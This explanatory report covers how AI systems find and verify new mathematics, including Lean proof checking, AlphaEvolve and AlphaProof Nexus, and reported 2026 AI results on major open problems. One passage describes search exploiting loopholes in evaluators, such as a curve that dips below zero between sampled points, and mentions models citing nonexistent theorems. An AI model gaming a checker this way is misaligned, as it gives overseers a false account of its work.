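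80,000 Hours notes that company leaders can also see the next generation of models before outsiders do, and that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress despite being too optimistic. It guesses that AGI will arrive later than they say, but perhaps by only a few years.

Amodei's and Altman's calls for a slowdown are weak evidence that they are sincere. Slower progress would cost their companies money, but the calls have cost them little so far. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported Amodei's appeal alongside METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up. A warning that a product may be dangerously powerful can also attract investors.

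Employees may believe in early dates for reasons unrelated to the share price. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement, and that the researchers had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be wrong. Some also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who considers himself a moderate, argues in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) that San Francisco's competitive culture amplifies any concern about AI. He recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't appear when predicted.

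Academics face pressures too. One professor told Field and colleagues that people in universities who don't criticise an idea seem to know too little about it. Another interviewee said that academics who raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot", and a third mentioned the fear of losing funding. Sceptics can also have money at stake. LeCun's company, for example, will be worth more if language models reach a limit and his alternative doesn't.

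The interviews can't show how strong these pressures are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted were not a random sample, since ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field alone drew up the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort participants into positions such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". The basic contrast between companies and universities is believable, but the exact counts deserve little weight.

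An expert's employer doesn't always determine their view. Erdil works for a leading AI company, but Erdil's median forecast is one of the later ones. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

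## How does AI find a new mathematical result, and how is it checked?

AI systems find new mathematics mainly in three ways. They can evolve programs that search for a better example, build a proof piece by piece while a computer checks it, or reason at length in ordinary language. The first two methods include an automatic check. With the third, somebody has to read the argument or translate it into a formal language. Even when a proof is correct, people still have to confirm that it proves the statement they meant and that nobody had proved it before.

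### Evolutionary search

Many open problems ask for the best object of some kind. For example, what is the largest number of lines one can draw between 50 points without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines? A computer can start with a random drawing, add or remove a line, keep the change if it helps, and repeat. But this method often gets stuck on a mediocre drawing that no small change improves.

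Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve makes its changes to programs instead of drawings. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores what it produces.
2. A language model takes some of the better programs and writes altered versions of them.
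3. The evaluator scores the new versions.
4. The best ones become the starting point for the next round.

This helps because short programs can often describe elegant mathematical objects. The best drawing for the 50-point problem has 175 lines and is highly symmetrical, so a short program can produce it, whereas most mediocre drawings have no simple description.

Calling a language model is slow, however, so AlphaEvolve usually writes programs that *search* for an object. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single call to the model can therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates.

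The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Javier Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but the team often needed only a day or two, even in fields it didn't know well. The results depended on advice from people, though. On one problem, AlphaEvolve found only weaker constructions until the team told it what size was possible, and then it reached that size.

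An example usually settles only half of such a question. A drawing with 175 lines proves that 175 is possible, but not that 176 is impossible. If a program works for every size anyone has tried, someone still has to prove that it always works.

Georgiev and colleagues did this for a problem about Kakeya sets. The problem uses a grid of *p* × *p* × *p* points whose edges wrap round, where *p* is a prime number. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction that slightly improved the best known bound for infinitely many primes. Deep Think, a Google system that reasons in ordinary language, worked out a formula for the construction's size and a proof. Another DeepMind system, AlphaProof, then formalised the proof. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof was too hard for AlphaProof to formalise, so the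 mathematicians checked it by hand.

### What Lean checks

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Here is a complete Lean theorem, which states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
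```

The first three lines, up to `:= by`, are the statement. `Nat` means the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and `∃` means "there exists". If *a* is twice some number *k*, and *b* is twice some number *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice some number *n*.

The last three lines are the proof. According to Lean's official manual, proving that something exists only requires supplying a suitable value and showing that it works. The proof supplies *k* + *m* as the value of *n*. It then replaces *a* and *b* with 2*k* and 2*m*, and uses the library fact `Nat.mul_add` to show that 2(*k* + *m*) = 2*k* + 2*m*.

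Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows and that the steps lead to the stated theorem. If the last line had supplied *k* + *m* + 1 instead, Lean would have rejected the proof. Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing step, so a finished proof must not contain that word.

### Proof search with a checker

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus starts with a Lean file that contains a statement and `sorry` where the proof should be. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of the system. In the simplest, a language model edits the proof, and Lean checks it and returns any error messages to the model. If the proof still has gaps at the end of a session, the model adds a note about what it has learned, and the next session continues from there.

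In the full version, several prover agents work on the same problem and share a database of partial proofs. They can send a small gap in a proof to AlphaProof, which may prove the missing claim, disprove it or fail. Lean can't rank partial proofs by how promising they are, so a cheaper language model compares them and gives them ratings like those of chess players. The provers usually continue from highly rated attempts, but sometimes try neglected ones.

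One problem the system solved dates from 1996 and concerns sums of two numbers, the first written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question was whether the share of whole numbers that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level as one counts higher. The model predicted that it doesn't and split the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. The model then broke that part into smaller claims, including one about powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, and AlphaProof proved them all.

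Those powers matter because a power of 3 close to a power of 4 leaves a gap in the sums just below them. For example, 3⁵ = 243 is close to 4⁴ = 256. The largest special number below 243 in base 3 is 121, and the largest below 256 in base 4 is 85. Their sum is 206, so nothing from 207 to 242 can be a sum of the required kind. The full proof uses such close powers to thin out the set step by step.

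This question is one of more than 1,200 that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left behind. AlphaProof Nexus tried the 353 that were available in Lean and solved nine. The nine come from seven numbered problems, and two are variants of the original question. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Each Erdős solution cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures.

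In many failed attempts, the model's proof depended on one unproved claim that restated the problem. In others, it relied on "known" theorems that didn't exist. A human reader might have missed either fault in a long argument, but in Lean both appeared as gaps marked `sorry`.

Tsoukalas and colleagues later found that the simplest version could also solve all nine Erdős problems, though the full version was two to five times cheaper on two of them. This is weaker evidence for simplicity than it seems, because the comparison covers only problems that the full version had already solved. But newer results also suggest that a better language model matters more than an elaborate system built around it. In tests reported in *OEIS Open* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the same 492 conjectures and GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. The average cost was $10 or less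 per conjecture resolved.

Harder problems still cost much more. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI systems each had $300 per problem to spend on 68 open Erdős problems chosen for their interest and difficulty. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other systems solved none. Including its failures, Astra's cost per solution was about

68 × $300 ÷ 2 = $10,200

### Why a checkable answer helps twice

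A proof checker such as Lean can mark a model's practice proofs automatically, and those marks can serve as the training signal for reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and it reached the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

After training, the same check works as a filter. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

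1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Lean can pick out the correct proofs automatically. Without it, a mathematician would have to read 300 confidently worded arguments, about 297 of them wrong. Checking a proof also takes less time than writing one. On a public proof service described in *Eureka* (2026), the language model accounts for 86% of running time and Lean for 9%.

Lean's error messages also help models find proofs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, includes a test on 100 statements that weren't open problems. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of them in a single attempt without tools and 68% when it could use Lean and revise its work. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 26.5% to 62%. The models with access to Lean could also run other commands, so Lean may not account for all of the improvement.

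A checker with a loophole can do harm in both roles, because the search tends to find the loophole. Georgiev and colleagues saw this with AlphaEvolve, whose evaluators were ordinary programs written for each problem. For example, if an evaluator checks only a thousand points to test whether a curve stays above zero, a program can get a high score with a curve that dips below zero between those points.

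### Reasoning in ordinary language

AlphaProof Nexus has succeeded mostly in areas such as number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), where Lean's library is well developed. A model that writes proofs in ordinary language can use ideas from any field, but somebody has to check those proofs for mistakes.

In October 2025, the mathematician Ernest Ryu did that job himself. He wanted to prove that a well-known method for finding the lowest value of a function always settles down instead of swinging back and forth for ever. The question dated from 1983. According to Quanta Magazine, ChatGPT repeatedly gave him false proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu kept the correct parts and put them into his next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

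Liam Price, an amateur who dropped out of university, uses AI for much of the checking. He asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy of the chatbot criticise it, and repeats this until the argument seems to hold. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that companies now build software to run similar loops automatically.

Such software can help, but it raises the cost. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a challenge in which expert referees grade AI answers to research questions. The system cost about $350 per problem. GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per problem, solved four of the nine problems in the comparison at about $12 per problem, so the system cost about 29 times as much. *QED* (2026), which describes an open-source team of agents, reports costs of roughly $50 to $1,000 for individual cases.

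Fluent writing makes false proofs harder to spot. During an earlier round of First Proof, in February 2026, the organiser Lauren Williams said a model would produce a confident solution about 90% of the time. The mathematician Daniel Litt looked at many of the proofs circulating online and found most bogus, as Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*.

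Important results attract expert readers. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had refuted Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns points in a plane, and published a paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed the proof. But Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, also sees AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read, not even the people who posted them.

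Formalising a proof afterwards can solve this problem. In January 2026, Price and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, which is about divisibility. Barreto then used another AI system, Aristotle, to certify the proof. The formal version can be long. In 2025, a DeepMind agent called Aletheia solved the main case of problem 1051 in ordinary language. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how a team of agents later turned the research paper on that problem into 8,513 lines of Lean.

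### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the author of the theorem about even numbers makes a small change to its first line:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Rat)
```

`Rat` stands for the rational numbers, which include fractions. The theorem still looks right, and Lean will accept almost the same proof, using the matching library fact about fractions. But every rational number is twice some rational number, so they all count as "even". For example, 3 is 2 × 3/2. The proof is valid, but the theorem is no longer about even numbers.

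Real errors can be just as small. One definition in the Formal Conjectures collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, however, a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those above its highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. Contributors have fixed 291 misstatements in the collection. In nearly half, the person formalising the problem had misrepresented it, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from misunderstanding how Lean represents numbers and other objects.

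Sometimes the original problem is poorly stated. Problem 728 had a trivial answer as written because Erdős had left out a condition. AlphaProof Nexus exposed a vague use of the word "density" in the problem about bases 3 and 4. After people corrected the statement, the system solved that version too. It also solved a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for functions with real values, but Green then explained that he had meant complex values.

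A program called Comparator guards against tampering. It rebuilds the original statement in a fresh project, confirms that the solver hasn't changed it, rejects `sorry` and any unapproved assumptions, and runs the proof through Lean's kernel again. It can't detect an error in the original statement.

Small tests can catch mistakes in the statement itself. For example, trying to prove that 3 isn't even would quickly reveal the mistake in the `Rat` version. For the integer sequences, AlphaProof Nexus first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures also have experts review every new statement, and they regularly run AI provers on the whole collection. When a prover settles an open problem there, the problem was usually misstated, so people inspect every such result.

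Writing the statement before anyone has a solution also helps, because nobody can then adjust the statement to fit the solution. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used a statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes.

These precautions leave some errors. An audit of the 100 statements in the collection's test set found that 14 didn't faithfully express the original. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, and four were impossible to prove. The other three were weaker than intended, and only these could make a system look better than it was.

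### Forgotten answers and new proofs

A check in Lean doesn't show whether somebody proved the same theorem decades ago. In October 2025, confusion over whether results were new embarrassed OpenAI. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which found a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then found published solutions to nine more problems and partial answers to another eleven the same way.

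Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, repeated the news but called the problems "previously unsolved". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with the answer. Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised, according to Nusca (2025) in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*.

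The searches were still impressive. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains why people had missed some of the answers. The paper that settled problem 515 proved a more general result in different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. The answer to problem 1043 was in a brief side remark in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. Finding these answers required mathematical understanding but not a new proof.

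Bloom and others began to post failed AI searches on the site as evidence that a problem was open. This evidence is useful, but a search can miss a published answer. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced that AI had solved problem 333 on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977.

A model can also reproduce a published proof without citing it. Two researchers asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several wrong answers, it gave them an elegant proof of half the result, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the full answer almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's argument was exactly the same as his. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro about the problem in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper.

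Counts of problems solved with AI often combine new solutions with old ones that AI found in the literature. According to Howlett, AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" status by February 2026, mostly by searching the literature. A DeepMind team reported results on 13 of 700 problems listed as open, but its AI solved only four itself and found old solutions to the other nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is therefore not a success rate for proving theorems. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 687 problems also have forgotten solutions.

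## Which open mathematical problems has AI solved?

Between May and December 2026, AI solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and hundreds of less famous open problems. In most cases people chose the problem and AI found the proof or counterexample, though a mathematician sometimes guided the work closely.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result | System | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | False | OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians |
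| July | Cycle double cover conjecture | True | GPT-5.6 Sol | Short, readable proof |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | False | Claude Fable 5 | Direct calculation |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | Smooth flows can break down | OpenAI internal model | Lean |
| 6 October | 372 problems | 63% fully solved | OpenAI internal model | Lean, for fewer than half |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | True | Claude | Lean |
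| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | False | OpenAI internal model | Lean |

### From May to August

The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four others at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so there are about two pairs per point. If the spacing shrinks to 1/5, each point has twelve others at distance 1, because a point three steps across and four steps up is also five steps, or one unit, away (3² + 4² = 5²). That gives about six pairs per point. Finer grids can give more, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs per point would always grow more slowly than any fixed power of the number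 of points.

OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this limit. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers needed only a week to adapt the technique and disprove another major conjecture.

The cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, is that in a network of dots joined by lines, one can choose loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, since each edge borders two faces. The conjecture does not apply to networks in which a single line is the only link between two parts, because no loop can cross that line and return.

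OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved a 50-year-old mathematical conjecture in July. OpenAI staff chose the problem and wrote a prompt telling the model to use up to 64 agents and spend at least eight hours before giving up. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the proof as a combination of methods people had already tried. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, was surprised by how short it was. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suspects that a problem's reputation for difficulty puts people off, and he expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

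The Jacobian conjecture was disproved the same month. It concerns polynomial maps, which move every point of a space according to formulas built from sums and products. According to the conjecture, if such a map changes all volumes by the same non-zero factor, another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample must meet this volume condition but send two different points to the same place. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found one with Claude Fable 5 on 19 July (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). The equation was short enough to fit in a tweet (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*), so anyone with algebra software could check it.

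OpenAI followed with ten more results from an early version of its Astra model, on questions on which there had been no real progress for at least a decade. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) notes that each result cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

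### Navier–Stokes

The Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or the equations can break down, for example because the speed at some point becomes infinite. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the equations can break down. A breakdown means that the equations stop describing real water in some extreme cases, not that the water can reach infinite speed.

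The proof cost millions of dollars in computing power, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). It also started a dispute over credit. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken on the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied all the allegations, Scientific American reported.

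The dispute doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. OpenAI wrote its whole result in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), and Buckmaster and Alpöge also used Lean. By late November, TechSpot was treating the problem as solved.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and says it solved special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Its success rate for full solutions was therefore about

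0.63 × 372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 6%

This is still remarkable, because the problems were major and needed very little human work. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

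Mathematicians recognised problems they had worked on for years. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects their signed comments. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory, on the list. Roman Sauer found that the model had used one of his favourite tricks in two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative.

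Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) puts the share at about a third. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. But nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some papers also depend on others in the release. One, on whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed, so a serious mistake in either would invalidate it.

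### What the Riemann hypothesis says about primes

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number *x*. For one million, the formula gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, would, if true, limit how large this error can become.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which one can write either as a sum over all whole numbers or as a product over all primes:

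ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

These formulas work when *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function's zeros, the values of *s* where it equals zero, determine the errors in the prime count. A zero with real part β contributes an error that grows roughly like x^β. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that these real parts are all exactly 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if true, it gives the best possible control over the error.

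AI took three steps towards the answer in 2026. The last column of the table ignores smaller factors. For comparison, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴.

| Month | What AI proved | Largest possible error in the count below 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| August | At least 67.2% of the zeros have real part 1/2 | No new limit |
| October | No zero has a real part above 7/8 | About 10²¹ |
| November | All the zeros have real part 1/2 | About 10¹² |

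The August result came from Anthropic, whose staff had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. After a first run failed, they told it to "believe in yourself", according to Axios' *AI is changing math*. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other agents. It raised the share of zeros known to have real part 1/2 above 41.6%, but didn't prove the hypothesis. A larger share doesn't limit the error, because a single zero elsewhere could still make the error large.

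The October result, part of OpenAI's release, was the first to rule out zeros in a strip of fixed width. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), called it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. He predicted that people and AI might together prove the full hypothesis by 2050, and Alpöge and Claude proved it that November.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

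Alpöge had planned since he was a student to work on the Riemann hypothesis eventually. The timeline in his announcement begins on 6 October. He credits one of OpenAI's arguments, which he recognised as part of an older method by Sergei Stepanov.

Stepanov's method settles a version of Riemann's question for curves over finite number systems, where the task is to count points. One constructs a function that is zero at every point being counted. If the function can have at most *D* zeros, counting repeated ones, and it has an *m*-fold zero at each of *N* points, then

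N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D ÷ m

If *D* is 1,000, there can be at most 1,000 points when each is a single zero, but at most 100 when each is a tenfold zero. Repeated zeros therefore give a much tighter limit, but finding them normally requires calculus, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked together in a simpler setting. This led him and Claude to examine chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift imitates one more repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for the first million numbers. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians.

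He writes that he guided the two of them to the right problem but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Some of the proof uses mathematics he hasn't mastered. This is his own account. Because Claude compiled the timeline, he warns that he may have to correct parts of it.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November, Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library, certified the proof the next day.

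The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked Alpöge's proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted, which removes most of the risk of proving the wrong theorem. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

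Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the proof depends on. A mistake would have to get past all of these programs, so the result is more secure than most theorems that only people have checked.

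On the same day, Alessandro Maria Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, released a rival proof of the generalised hypothesis, reportedly developed without AI. This proof was much harder to check because it did not use Lean. Mathematicians using several AI models soon found problems in the draft, and IANS (2026) reported that Masullo would have to resolve them before others could accept the proof.

Nobody has yet published a complete, readable version of Alpöge and Claude's proof. Alpöge wrote that an AI-generated text would run to more than 250,000 pages of "slop", and TechSpot repeated the figure. He later admitted that he was joking and had padded the document. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

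Other people have made some progress. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, reduced the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. The shorter proof passed the same kinds of check. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide that derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but the inequality depends on thirteen assumptions that the guide doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves out one essential estimate. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

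### Spheres in four dimensions

The original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved, concerns three-dimensional spaces. In four dimensions, mathematicians distinguish between matching a space to a sphere continuously, which can create sharp creases, and matching it smoothly, which cannot. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly.

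An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The main result has a proof in Lean. Mathematicians had known since the 1950s that exotic spheres exist in seven dimensions, but no method had settled the four-dimensional case.

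### How much is solved, and what is left?

By early December, mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 open mathematical problems that papers mention most often, all within six months, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). Fewer were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Counting mentions favours old problems with well-known names, which may not be the most important ones. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which matters more. OpenAI's October release alone includes proofs for 90 of those 500 problems, or 18%, according to Leech and colleagues. On both lists, a large share of the best-known problems were solved within months.

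In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI's results were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. Counterexamples no longer look like a special strength of AI. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they make up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release. The claim about known techniques has held up better. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Alpöge calls the Riemann proof a descendant of Stepanov's. But human mathematicians also build most new proofs from old methods, so this sets AI apart less clearly than it may seem.

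OpenAI's model made no progress on more than 3,600 of the problems it tried for the October release, and four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still unsolved in late November. One of the four is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which links how many solutions in fractions certain equations have to the behaviour of a related function. OpenAI says it has proved the conjecture's full formula for "almost all" members of each of many infinite families of these equations, but the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) notes that these results had no Lean proof.

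Another is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Checking a completed sudoku is easy, for example, but nobody knows a fast method for solving very large ones. Most specialists expect the answer to be no. Quanta Magazine reported on 3 December that the question was still open. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in November that he now feels a proof "is not far". But Lance Fortnow, another specialist, writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he sees no good approach and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine.

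### What is a proof worth if nobody understands it?

A proof settles whether a statement is true even if nobody can read it. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version, and with the new proof they no longer need that assumption. For example, one test for whether a number *n* is prime repeats a short calculation with different starting values. The generalised hypothesis guarantees that trying every value up to 2(ln n)² is enough, which is about 106,000 values for a 100-digit number. This guarantee has little practical use, though, because a few dozen random starting values make the answer almost certain.

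A proof that people can't follow is much less help with the next problem. The unit-distance result led to another discovery within a week because people could understand the argument. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its real product. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them would find new uses, some of them practical. He adds that AI could do this work too, if people were happy to leave the understanding to machines.

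Mathematicians have relied before on a proof that, according to Quanta Magazine, no human had ever fully grasped. That proof, the classification of finite simple groups, runs to tens of thousands of pages. The company Axiom Math formalised it this autumn and found 96 errors, all minor and correctable. But people wrote that proof, so somebody had understood each part, whereas some steps of the Riemann proof may never have been clear to any person.

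On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Tao has also compared good open problems to a resource that people can mine only once. He warns, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas secret.

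In a harsher comment for Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton says he thinks the October release would be a great way to destroy the mathematical community, because open problems give researchers long-term goals and a measure of progress. He also objects that OpenAI named no authors and didn't submit the papers to journals.

Others welcome the results. Tim Santens called them "almost unbelievable" and said he had thought the October result on the zeta function was science fiction. Abhishek Saha, who used GPT-5.5 Pro to do weeks of routine work in a day, compares his new role to a conductor's. Aaronson is impatient with the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work. He imagines G. H. Hardy of Cambridge making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of new formulas. But Aaronson also wants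 mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, so people can welcome the theorems without approving of how the companies produced or released them.

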